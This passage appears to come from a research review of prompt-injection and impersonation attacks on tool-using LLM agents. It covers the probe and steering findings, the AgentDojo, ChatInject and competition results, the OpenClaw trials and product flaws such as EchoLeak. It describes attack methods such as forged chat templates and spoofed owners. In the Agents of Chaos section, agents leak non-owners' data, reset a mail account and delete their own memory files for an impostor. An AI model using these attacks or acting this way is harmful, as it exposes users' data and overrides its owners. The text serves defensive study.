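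Yu and colleagues applied the same direction in the hidden states to AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks with injected instructions. At a late layer, it separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.835. But in the simulated Slack workspace, editing the states along this direction left the attack success rate near its starting value of 34.6%, while editing them along a direction calculated from successful and failed attacks lowered it to 21.2%. Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results. A role signal can therefore predict whether an attack succeeds even when changing the signal has little effect on success.

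This doesn't refute the causal claim of Ye and colleagues, because the direction wasn't their Userness direction. It also came from simple prompts and may not represent role the same way during a long agent task. In a simpler controlled test, an edit by Yu and colleagues lowered attack success from 46% to 26%.

Their most striking edit is hard to interpret. They took pairs of requests for different tools and replaced one request's value along the role direction with the other's. This changed the choice of tool in 82% to 98% of cases in layers 18 to 22, but never in layers 8 to 16. Both requests in each pair were genuine instructions and differed only in the tool they required, so the "role" direction must also carry information about which tool to call.

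### Signals that predict which instruction wins

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, trained probes on which of two conflicting rules a model followed. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible rules about the form or wording of a reply, and put one rule in the system message and the other in the user's message. All eight models they tested followed a rule at least 94% of the time when no other rule conflicted with it. When the rules conflicted, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message only 10% of the time.

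The researchers trained probes to predict which rule that model would follow, using its hidden state at the last token before the reply. The best probe had a balanced accuracy of 97%, where guessing gives 50%. Much of this accuracy could come from details of the trial, because some rules nearly always win. A classifier given only the rules, their placement and the style of the prompts reached 80%, so the hidden state added 17 points. The best probes reached 95% on Qwen2.5-7B and 93% on gpt-oss-20b, again well above what the trial descriptions alone could predict.

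These probes predict the outcome but do not identify its cause, because their training labels are the same whether a model misidentified the source of an instruction or gave the wrong source priority.

In a smaller test, Ye and colleagues predicted outcomes from perceived role alone. They gave gpt-oss-20b 160 conflicts between system and user instructions and measured the ratio between Systemness and Userness before the model replied. The ratio predicted whether the model would follow the user's instruction with an AUROC of 0.74, against 0.59 for text length. This is clearly better than guessing but leaves many outcomes unexplained. The outcome probes were much more accurate on the same model, which suggests that perceived role is only part of what decides a conflict, although the two studies used different conflicts and different measures of accuracy.

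Balp-Straffon and colleagues also tried to change the outcome by adding a direction to Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states. Adding the average of four probes, each trained on one conflict, raised compliance with the system message from 13% to 53% of coherent replies. Adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it to only 16%. They tested the first edit on four conflicts in one model, and it had little effect in two of the eight arrangements of those conflicts.

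*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) also found that, in every model tested, the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment differed from the one that best changed the model's behaviour. An accurate linear probe therefore shows that hidden states contain some information, but not that the model uses it, or uses it in the form the probe detects.

The role probes work on conversations and attacks unlike their training passages, which is a harder test than most probes have passed. Their exact scores, however, depend on how researchers train them. Edelman and colleagues rebuilt them in more than 100 configurations and found even the best ones less reliable at spotting role spoofing than probes trained on whole artificial conversations. They call the original design an "inconsistent interpretability tool". It trains probes on single messages, so the training data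 never include a change of speaker, which is what role spoofing imitates. The finding that user-style text keeps a high Userness in tool tags is therefore more secure than the figures of 76% to 88%.

### Style against structure

Both groups agree that real role tags have too little influence, but they disagree about what models use instead. Ye and colleagues think style overrides the tags. Edelman and colleagues think models combine content with structure, such as imitation message boundaries, and that the mix varies by model.

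The tests that put conversations in the wrong tags only partly support the first view. Style outweighed the real tags in all four models, but the tests included no imitation boundaries, so they cannot show whether style would outweigh those too.

The 212 frames provide some of the missing evidence, which favours the mixed account. The request's style never changed, but its Userness varied with the surrounding text. The five frames with the highest Userness all imitated the structure of a chat format. Ye and colleagues call style the dominant cue but acknowledge that it is not the only one. None of their experiments compares the effect of style with that of the surrounding text.

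For the system role, they found that position matters more than tags. A correctly tagged system message placed 100 tokens into the input of gpt-oss-20b scored about 5% Systemness, while untagged text at the start scored close to 100%. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' earlier behavioural finding that fine-tuned models gave special weight to whatever came first.

In "Who Said What", Edelman and colleagues asked models who had sent messages, and separated the effect of content from that of structure. Fake structure misled Gemini 3.6 Flash far more than content did, so style cannot be the main cue for every model. However, this result comes from the model's answers, not its hidden states.

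The two sets of results are compatible if training changes which cue a model relies on. Edelman and colleagues' toy network relied on style until adversarial training made it rely on structure. The four open models may have had less training against misleading content than Gemini 3.6 Flash, but neither group of researchers has tested this. On present evidence, style can outweigh real tags in several open models, and fake structure can mislead at least some commercial ones.

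### Do the results extend to larger models?

Ye and colleagues tested their role probes on models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work. Their results on the two gpt-oss models give little reason to expect size alone to solve the problem. The larger model has about six times as many parameters, but user-style text in tool tags still scored 85% Userness on it, compared with 88% on the smaller one. Changing the tags from user to tool lowered Userness by only 3 points on the larger model and by 12 on the smaller one.

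Balp-Straffon and colleagues saw the opposite trend in behaviour. They gave models two competing rules and compared how often a model followed one of them when it was in the system message with how often it did so when both were in the user's message. In the Gemma 4 family, using the system message barely changed the smallest model's compliance but raised the 31-billion-parameter model's by 45 percentage points. This comparison tests whether models distinguish operators from users, not users from tools, so a larger model could respect system messages and still mistake a tool result for a user's request.

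Forged reasoning also worked on commercial models, and removing its style made it less effective on every model tested. However, the evidence that role confusion explains this comes only from open models. Outside researchers cannot access the hidden states of GPT-5 and similar models, so only their developers can run the same probes on them.

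## Trials of impersonation against tool-using agents

In an impersonation trial, researchers give an agent an ordinary task and plant instructions, written to look as if they came from its user or operator, in something the agent will read. They usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

A success rate means little without a baseline, because agents also refuse some requests from their real users. Suppose an agent carries out 30% of the spoofed requests in a test. If it would carry out 90% of the same requests for its user, the impostor succeeded only a third as often as the user would have. If it would carry out only 30% for its user, the impostor succeeded as often as the user would have, and the agent was protected only by its reluctance to carry out such requests for anyone.

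### Spoofed requests against real ones

Edelman and colleagues measured this baseline for six commercial models in AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated agent tasks. For each model, they drew more than a hundred random pairs of tasks from the benchmark's office tasks. Each pair had one legitimate task and one an attacker might want done. In the control condition, the user asked for the legitimate task and, once the agent had finished, asked for the attacker's task too. In the injection condition, the user asked only for the legitimate task, and the attacker's request arrived inside a tool result, formatted to look as if the result had ended and the user had written again.

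| Model | Carried out when the user asked | Carried out when spoofed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

Claude Opus 5 followed spoofed requests slightly more often than real ones, but the difference is within the margin of error. Edelman and colleagues doubt that the model is actually more likely to follow injections than users' requests.

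The impostor succeeded less often with Opus 5 than with Sonnet 5, at 29.7% against 43.2%, but the baseline shows that this was because Opus 5 did fewer of these tasks for anybody. Opus 5 did about as much for the impostor as for its user, while Sonnet 5 did much more for its user. Some of the tasks look suspicious whoever asks, such as one in which the agent must send a security code from the user's mail to an outside address and then delete the sent message. Refusing tasks because they look suspicious doesn't protect the user when an attacker asks for something ordinary.

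The control counts completed tasks, so a low figure may reflect inability as well as refusal. The ratio also compares totals, so a model could reach 100% by completing one set of tasks for its user and a partly different set for the impostor.

Edelman and colleagues therefore built a simpler testbed, in which nothing about a request marks it as hostile. It has 24 tasks in five settings: bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control. Each task requires the agent to fetch information with one tool and act on it with another. Any task can be the user's request in one run and the attacker's in the next. Every correct answer is a specific tool call, so an agent cannot pass by doing nothing.

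Without an attack, all the models made the right call more than 95% of the time. Under attack, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 carried out the attacker's task in every case, Sonnet 5 in 98.8% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 98.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 72.5%. A model's resistance in one trial is a poor guide to its resistance in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted the most in this trial, but in AgentDojo it did nearly as much for the impostor as for the user. Opus 4.8 showed some resistance in AgentDojo and none in this trial.

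In the main AgentDojo trial, tool output reached the model exactly as the attacker wrote it, except that the attacker could not insert real special tokens. But many tools escape their output, replacing line breaks, quotation marks and similar characters with codes, which spoils a forged layout. AgentDojo normally does this by writing results in YAML, a text format for structured data, so the trial's figures are not comparable with other AgentDojo scores.

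Escaping reduced the impostor's success when Edelman and colleagues repeated the trial on two models. In YAML, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was 86.6%, and the attack on Opus 5 failed. But in JSON, another common format, the ratio was 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5.

### What a forged layout adds

An agent might obey a spoofed request as readily as a real one simply because it obeys any instruction it reads, regardless of the apparent sender. To rule that out, a trial has to compare the forged message with the same instruction in plain text. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) made this comparison for a similar attack. In the plain version, a tool result contained an attention-grabbing opening followed by a malicious instruction. The forged version imitated the target model's chat template, so that the opening looked like a system message and the instruction looked like a user message.

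On AgentDojo, plain injections succeeded in 5.18% of cases on average across six open-weight models, and the forged layout raised this to 32.05%. On InjecAgent, another benchmark of injected instructions, the average rose from 15.13% to 45.90%. Two of the models, GLM-4.5 and GPT-oss-120b, had ignored almost every plain injection. With the forged layout, GLM-4.5 followed 57.3% of injections on InjecAgent and GPT-oss-120b followed 51.4% on AgentDojo.

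Chang and colleagues also fabricated whole conversations in which a user appears to explain why the action is needed and the assistant agrees. This persuasion had little effect unless the conversation looked like real messages. On InjecAgent, the attacks succeeded 52.33% of the time on average in the forged layout, but less than 8% of the time when the same conversation was plain text with a name before each turn.

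The gain varied by model. On InjecAgent, the attack success rate against Grok-2 rose only from 16.5% to 17.7%. Chang and colleagues suggest that Grok-2's template marks roles only lightly, so imitating it gives injected text little authority. That can be only part of the reason, since the success rate against Grok-2 on AgentDojo tripled, from 6.1% to 19.3%.

Some of the gain may also depend on whether the software converted the forged markers into real special tokens, which Zhan and colleagues found more effective than imitations. Edelman and colleagues ensured that their forged markers reached the model as ordinary text.

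The attacks also often disrupted the user's own task. Qwen3-235B completed 50.9% of users' AgentDojo tasks under plain injection but 28.3% under the forged layout, so some users would have noticed that their work was not done.

Together, ChatInject and the AgentDojo trial show that an instruction in a forged layout is much more effective than a plain one, and can be nearly as effective as one from the real user. However, neither study reports both comparisons for the same models. A successful attack also does not show whether the model mistook the text for its user's or only gave it more weight because of the layout.

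### A public competition

Trials by a few researchers test only the attacks those researchers think of. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead reports on a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, run by the security company Gray Swan with AI developers and UK and US government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 distinct attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Success rates by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

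The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer screen. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to make the agent perform. They controlled one passage of outside text, such as an email or a product review. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent performed the action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those also met the second condition.

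Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. The table gives the success rates of the strategies that involve impersonation or forgery, and of three others for comparison.

| Strategy | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reasoning by the agent | 13,878 | 4.3% |
| Fake message boundaries | 56,603 | 4.0% |
| Fabricated user and assistant messages | 56,909 | 3.7% |
| Fake system prompt | 81,879 | 3.6% |
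| Posing as an authority or the user | 111,270 | 3.4% |
| Claiming urgency | 64,244 | 3.3% |
| Redefining words to make the action seem harmless | 34,273 | 1.9% |
| Emotional appeals | 1,152 | 1.6% |

Posing as an authority or the user was among the most popular strategies, but it succeeded no more often than average. This doesn't show that impersonation is weak. The average attempt combined about four strategies, so the same attempts often count towards several strategies' success rates. Participants also chose their own strategies, so each rate depends partly on who favoured that strategy and which model they were attacking. The category also includes any claim to be somebody important, while role spoofing falls mostly under fake boundaries and fabricated messages.

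Those two strategies did better when the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that used them worked about 30% of the time, ranking in the top three with attacks that supplied the text of a tool call. Fake reasoning, the best strategy in the competition and the one Ye and colleagues had studied, was slightly less successful at 27%. Most of the rerun attacks had originally succeeded against weaker models, so the ranking might differ for attacks on the strongest models.

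### Impostors who forge no messages

An attacker may not need to forge anything if the software already gives strangers' messages the same label as the user's. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) found this in OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines and connect to their chat, mail and files. They installed it on a real server with working test accounts and a small cryptocurrency wallet, and tried 169 attacks on each of five models. The attacks aimed to send out wallet files, forward a summary of the inbox, disable the firewall, run an untrusted script or transfer cryptocurrency.

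The attacks' overall success rate ranged from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the channel mattered far more than the model. When a stranger simply asked in a shared group chat, the attack succeeded in all 15 cases on every model. Attacks with the same goals sent by email succeeded in 2% to 20% of 50 cases.

Zhao and colleagues traced the difference to OpenClaw's code. It passed messages from any member of a group chat to the model with the role "user", the same role it gave the owner's messages, but it passed emails as tool results. Even a model that read role labels perfectly would have failed this test, because the label on other members' messages was wrong.

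The group-chat cases provide a rough baseline for the emails. All five models carried out all five goals when the request had the user's label, so reluctance to do such things cannot explain why the email attacks mostly failed. By this measure, an email achieved at most a fifth of what a user's request could, far from the near-parity that Edelman and colleagues found. The comparison is loose because the chat messages asked directly, while the emails made the request as part of a story, but it suggests that the models could tell these emails from their users' requests fairly well.

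Some of the emails claimed to come from the agent's owner, including one version in which the owner had supposedly lost access to their usual account. Zhao and colleagues give no separate rate for these emails, but two of the ten email techniques posed as the owner, accounting for ten of the 50 cases. Opus 4.6 fell for only one email in total, so it resisted at least nine of those ten. GPT-5.3-Codex fell for ten emails, and anywhere from none to all of them could have been owner-spoofing cases.

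In customer service, the impostor may be the user. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) includes a small set of tasks in which a support agent can look up accounts, verify identities, issue refunds and change email addresses. In one task, a caller who claims to be an important customer demands an urgent refund without verification. In another, a caller claims that a manager has authorised a change of email address. In a third, the control, a genuine customer completes the checks and asks for a refund.

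Across 14 models, agents failed 4.0% of runs without an active user and 16.9% of runs in which GPT-4o-mini played an active user. These rates count every failed run, including any in which the agent mishandled the genuine customer. The two conditions also differ in several other ways, including the number of turns, so the user's persuasion may not explain the whole increase. In a separate analysis of fewer models, none from the GPT-5 family, agents failed 5.4% of runs with an active user, so a few models probably account for much of the 16.9%.

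These three tasks are thin evidence, but they concern a different mistake from role spoofing. The caller really is the user of the chat, and the model can label every message correctly. Its mistake is accepting a claim about who that user is without using the tool that would check it.

### What developers report

AI companies publish their own prompt-injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In a direct attack, the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, an August 2026 update to OpenAI's card showed that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks generated by OpenAI's automated attacker. Indirect attacks, which are hidden in content that the agent reads, succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol. On the other two models in the family, Terra and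 Luna, they succeeded 3.32% and 2.94% of the time.

Digital Applied (2026) reports figures on coding agents from Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Attackers who adapted their methods and had 200 attempts per scenario succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8. Anthropic also states in the card that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan.

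An earlier Anthropic card, from February 2026, shows how much the number of attempts matters. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the rate without safeguards would have passed 85% by the tenth attempt. The slower rise implies that some targets were easy to compromise while others resisted nearly every attempt.

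In the competition, which provides figures from outside Google, 16% of the rerun attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Why low rates and near-parity can both be true

Some of the models with these low rates did badly against spoofed users, so the difference must come from the tests. Opus 4.8 resisted about 98% of adaptive attacks on coding agents, but it carried out 22.0% of spoofed requests in AgentDojo and all of them in the simpler testbed. Gemini 3 Pro was much more robust than its predecessor in the reruns, but it complied with an impostor nearly as often as with its user.

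The baseline explains part of the difference between the AgentDojo trial and the competition. A rate of 3% does not measure how many of the same actions the agent would have performed for its user. In the competition, the actions were plainly against the user's interests, so models could refuse many of them without working out who was asking. But the baseline cannot explain the whole difference, because even the raw success rates in the AgentDojo trial, 22% to 62%, are far higher than those in the competition.

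The mix of attacks matters more, because the competition's rate is an average over every attempt, including those by beginners and those that participants were still refining, whereas Edelman and colleagues used one well-made forgery. A model can resist nearly all of a large, varied set of attacks and still be seriously vulnerable to one kind that is rare in the set. Opus 4.5 stopped 99.5% of attempts in the competition, but participants found at least one successful attack in 13 of 37 scenarios.

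Researchers can also raise the success rate by selecting attacks that work. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, had an automated attacker refine each attack against a stand-in agent before trying it on others. One attack fabricated an email thread to suggest that the user had approved the release of confidential data. Attacks succeeded 25.2% of the time against Claude Code, the most robust agent they tested, and attacks by outsiders succeeded 55.7% of the time against agents built with Google's development kit.

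A fixed set of attacks is a weak test of a defence, because an attacker can study the defence and change tactics. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, they repeatedly generated candidate attacks, scored the results and used the best attacks to produce the next round. Depending on the defence, the attacks came from a search algorithm, a second model trained by reinforcement learning or human contestants. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

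Two of the defences try to make the user's real request stand out. One marks trusted text with delimiters, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets to find out whether a defence could be broken, regardless of the computing required, so an ordinary criminal might give up sooner.

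The attackers in Anthropic's coding test also adapted, so adaptation alone doesn't explain the gap for Opus 4.8. The two tests also covered different work, and an attacker who adapts may improve on familiar tricks without ever forging a user's message convincingly. The published figures don't show how many attempts used such a forgery.

Safeguards outside the model also affect whether attacks succeed. The competition's organisers asked vendors to switch off the filters that some of them apply by default, and Edelman and colleagues passed tool output to the models unfiltered, so both tests measured the model more than the product built around it. When Zhao and colleagues added a filter and a check on every tool call to OpenClaw with GPT-5.3-Codex, no attack achieved its goal, although they had written some of the rules specifically for these attacks. A commercial agent can therefore resist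 spoofing fairly well even if the model inside it follows spoofed requests as readily as real ones.

These percentages don't measure the chance that an agent in ordinary use will obey an impostor. TechRepublic makes this point about OpenAI's figures, and Dziemian and colleagues describe theirs as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because real attackers seldom see the conversation or know which tools the agent has. But a real attacker can send the same email to thousands of agents, so even a 0.5% success rate yields victims. The number of victims depends on how many people try, how often their text reaches an agent, and what that agent has permission to do. A laboratory trial fixes all three in advance.

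## Observation of agents in use

In a laboratory trial, the researchers decide who attacks, through which channel, and what the agent has permission to do. An agent in use receives messages from people its owner didn't anticipate, on several channels and over weeks. Evidence about such agents comes from one long experiment with deployed agents, accounts of flaws and breaches in commercial products, and a few users who noticed their agents obeying messages that nobody had sent.

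### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on OpenClaw, the software that Zhao and colleagues found labels every group-chat message as the user's. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and an unrestricted command line. Its memory and operating instructions were text files that the agent could rewrite and that OpenClaw added to the model's input on every turn. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, while Doug and Mira ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

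An agent's owner was the person who set it up and controlled its permissions. Everyone else was a non-owner, but owners and non-owners wrote to the agents on the same channels. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave, using methods such as impersonation, emotional pressure and planted documents.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to establish that serious vulnerabilities exist, and they state that they did not try to estimate failure rates. One counterexample is enough to prove that an agent can fail, whereas showing that it is robust takes far more evidence. Their cases don't show how often such failures happen.

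### Serving people who were not the owner

Many of the failures involved no impersonation. Non-owners, including people from outside the laboratory, asked the agents Doug and Mira to run shell commands, list and move files, and hand over data. The agents complied with most of these requests, even when doing so did not help the owner, and refused mainly those that looked obviously suspicious.

Ash disclosed more to a researcher who had been discussing lost emails with it. He rejected its suggestions, accused it of a breach of privacy and said that time was running out. When he then asked for a list of all messages since the day before, Ash sent him 124 records, most of them unrelated to him, with senders and subjects. He also asked for the text, and Ash supplied the contents of nine emails that did not concern him.

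The agent Jarvis managed email for a fictional owner. The researchers had planted a made-up social security number, bank account and medical details in the emails. When someone other than the owner asked for the social security number, Jarvis refused, but when he asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it with the number included. He had the same rights both times, so an agent that based its decision on who was asking would have given the same answer to both requests.

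In another case, a researcher gave Ash a fictional password to keep secret and then asked it to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails and eventually proposed resetting the whole mail account. It asked the researcher for confirmation twice, but did not ask the owner, whose account it was about to reset. The reset destroyed the agent's mail setup but left the email on the provider's server.

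The agents in these cases were confused deputies even though they misidentified nobody. They knew they were dealing with non-owners, but still used their owners' access for people who lacked it. The software may be partly responsible. If this version of OpenClaw labelled messages as Zhao and colleagues describe, the model received non-owners' Discord messages in the role it normally obeys. Not every favour was a breach, since an owner may well want an agent to help colleagues. But the agents mostly refused only what looked harmful, and someone can still extract private information from a mailbox through requests that seem harmless.

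### A copied name and an editable rulebook

Whether Ash recognised an impostor depended on the channel. A non-owner had been asking it for sensitive information about other users, and Ash had refused and referred the person to its owner. The non-owner then changed their Discord display name to the owner's. This failed in the same channel because a Discord account's user ID stays the same when its display name changes, and Ash noticed the mismatch.

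The non-owner then opened a private channel with Ash under the copied name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation from there, or the suspicions it had recorded, and it accepted the name and tone of the messages as sufficient evidence that the sender was its owner. On the impostor's instructions, Ash began preparing a system shutdown, deleted the files holding its memory, tool settings and character, changed its name and reassigned administrative access.

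Ash seems to have caught the first attempt by remembering a suspicious account rather than by recognising its owner. In the private channel, it had no memory of the account to rely on. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's user ID in the agent's instructions so that it can compare a newcomer's ID with the owner's on any channel.

After the two weeks, another researcher used the same trick to pose as the owner and falsely told Ash that a named man was trying to harm him and others. Ash emailed the warning to its contacts, and within minutes people in the study were asking about it. Of all the cases, these two are the clearest examples of an agent mistaking someone else for its owner and giving that person the owner's authority.

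Another non-owner gained lasting control of Ash through a "constitution" for the Discord server, which they persuaded Ash to help write. Ash saved a link to the constitution in its memory file, but the text was on GitHub, where the non-owner could keep editing it. The non-owner added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways, and a list of banned members. When the non-owner reminded Ash to check the constitution, it tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. When asked to enforce the bans, it removed people from the server, including some of the researchers. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked.

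This resembles the altered company wiki in OpenAI's Model Spec, except that the user there had told the agent to follow the wiki, whereas Ash's owner had delegated nothing. Ash had adopted the constitution's rules itself and saved a link to the document in its memory file, so whatever the non-owner wrote there next had the same standing as those rules. Because the non-owner added the harmful parts later, a record of authorship would have to cover each new version of the text, not just the one that existed when Ash saved the link.

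### Attempts that failed

Shapira and colleagues also describe five cases in which the agents mostly resisted. In one, a researcher tried to use an agent to spread harmful instructions to other agents. The researcher hid the instructions in encoded text inside a fake system announcement, then put them in a picture, then typed lines that looked like configuration commands. The agent decoded the text, read the picture and refused each time. It also rejected tags that claimed an administrator's authority, across more than 14 variations, replying that "fake authority tags don't grant authority".

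The reply states the correct rule, but the case doesn't show that the agent was applying it. The researcher asked it to help collect other agents' identifiers, spread a false alarm about data loss and explain how to start a car without its key. An agent might refuse these requests from anyone, including its owner. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agent responded to the meaning of the requests, not to their format or claimed authority. A better test of the tags would attach them to a harmless request that only the owner may make, for the same reason that the impersonation trials needed a baseline.

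In another case, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira from his own address, claiming to be their owner. He said an impostor had stolen the owner's Discord and email accounts, and asked the agents to ignore the impostor. Both identified the message as an attempt at manipulation and refused.

They then checked the claim by asking the owner's Discord account whether it was still in the owner's hands. The owner replied that he was still himself, and both agents took this as proof. Shapira and colleagues call the check circular, because a thief in control of the account would have said the same. The point can be put in terms of odds:

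odds(stolen, given the reply) = odds(stolen) × P(reply | stolen) / P(reply | not stolen)

If a thief and the real owner are equally likely to send that reply, it does not change the odds. The agents' agreement with each other also added little, since both relied on the same account.

Their decision was still sensible. An account that the owner had used all along deserves more trust than an email from an unfamiliar address, so the odds of theft were already low. Their mistake was to treat the reply as new evidence. The agents also rejected the researcher's offers to prove his identity with a photograph or by answering questions, and Doug objected that the claimant controlled these methods. Shapira and colleagues agree with the objection but point out that an owner who really had lost his accounts would then have no way to regain the agents' trust.

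Two other refusals concerned the action requested more than the identity of the requester. An agent refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even though the researcher said the address was her own and the exercise would hurt nobody. Jarvis refused to alter its owner's emails for a non-owner, although it had already disclosed them to him.

In the last of the five cases, a researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied, although they had the same owner and ran on the same model, so one outcome is weak evidence of how such agents will respond. When they later read each other's summaries in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the requests followed a pattern. Mira then adopted the stricter policy and asked their owner for guidance.

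The cases don't support a comparison between the two models. Ash, which accepted the copied name and the constitution, ran on Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira, which rejected the false owner, ran on Claude Opus 4.6. But the impostors used different methods and channels, and the false owner who emailed Doug and Mira never tried a copied name in a new private channel.

### The missing model of whom the agent serves

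Shapira and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a coherent representation of whom the agent serves, whom it is dealing with, whom its actions might affect and what it owes to each. OpenClaw's instructions name an owner, but the model cannot verify who that is. The researchers write that, in practice, agents "default to satisfying whoever is speaking most urgently, recently, or coercively".

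The disclosure of the 124 records and the mail reset that a non-owner confirmed both fit this description well. Other episodes suggest that the agents distinguished between people, but unevenly. A researcher whose name Ash had published without consent pressed it for larger and larger concessions, until it promised to leave the Discord server. Ash repeated this commitment for over an hour, but when its owner told it that it could stay, it agreed at once. When a non-owner asked Doug to arrange a meeting with its owner, Doug became suspicious and refused, but gave away the owner's private email address in the process.

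Shapira and colleagues go further. They argue that because a model receives both instructions and data as tokens, the two are fundamentally indistinguishable, and prompt injection is a structural feature that developers can't simply fix. Like David C's argument, this overlooks the special tokens that mark real message boundaries. It also fits some of their cases better than others. They list the copied display name as an example, but Discord supplied a reliable user ID, which software could have compared with the owner's before passing the message to the model. The constitution is a better example, because Ash had to decide which of the many texts it had saved or linked to should govern its behaviour, and checking an account ID would not have settled that.

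### Flaws and breaches in products

The agents in the study belonged to researchers who had agreed to the risk, but in commercial products the access at stake belongs to customers. The table compares four incidents in which an outsider's text or claim led a product to use authority that the outsider lacked.

| Incident | Where the text or claim came from | What it counted as | Authority used |
|---|---|---|---|
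| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | An email from any outsider | An instruction, though it is unclear whose | An employee's access to company data |
| ShareLeak, Copilot Studio, 2026 | A form open to outsiders | The operator's instructions | The access a company had given its agent |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2026 | A link that an outsider had prepared | The user's own search request | The access of the user who clicked |
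| Instagram account recovery, 2026 | A stranger in a support chat | The account holder's request | Meta's power to reset passwords |

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how an outsider could exploit this by sending an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot about a subject the email seemed to cover, Copilot would retrieve the email along with internal material, follow the email's instructions and send private data to the outsider's server. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

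Microsoft's classifier, which was meant to stop injected instructions before they reached the model, passed this email because the text read like advice to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI system. The access check passed too, because Copilot was answering an employee entitled to see the data. Ravia compares Copilot to a Unix program that runs with its owner's permissions no matter who starts it, and that an unprivileged program exploits. This describes a confused deputy under another name. The attack was not role spoofing, since the email never posed as a message from the user. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in practice. On 3 December 2026 the same laboratory published three more ways to steal data from Copilot by email, which *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents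 as successors to EchoLeak.

Companies use Copilot Studio to build their own agents. The security company Capsule found that someone could take over such an agent by filling in a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) explains that the software joined the form's text to the agent's system prompt, and the model mistook that text for system directives. The agent then sent company data to an outside server. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) is the official record of the flaw.

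The agent was a confused deputy here too, but the model may not have misattributed the instructions, because the software had put a stranger's words beside the operator's. The group-chat attacks on OpenClaw worked for much the same reason.

Capsule reported a similar flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's system for building agents. According to Claw Times, Capsule also found that Microsoft's January patch did not fully stop data from leaking, while Salesforce said it had fixed "the specific scenario described" and now asks a person to confirm email actions by default. In September, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reported more weaknesses that exposed customer records through prompt injection. Such flaws may recur partly because the repairs are narrow. The security company Zenity reported an earlier leak in Copilot Studio in 2025, then tested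 Microsoft's fix and concluded that it mainly filtered out known attack text, according to Zenity's account on the Cloud Security Alliance website.

SearchLeak is closest to the web attacks that Close described. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) explains that the attacker's instructions were in the search terms of a link to a Microsoft address. When an employee clicked the link, Copilot treated the instructions as the employee's search and could expose emails, files and one-time security codes. The request came from the employee's browser, under the employee's login, but the attacker had written it. In cross-site request forgery, a bank's website similarly mistakes an attacker's request for the customer's, with no language model involved.

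### The Instagram takeovers

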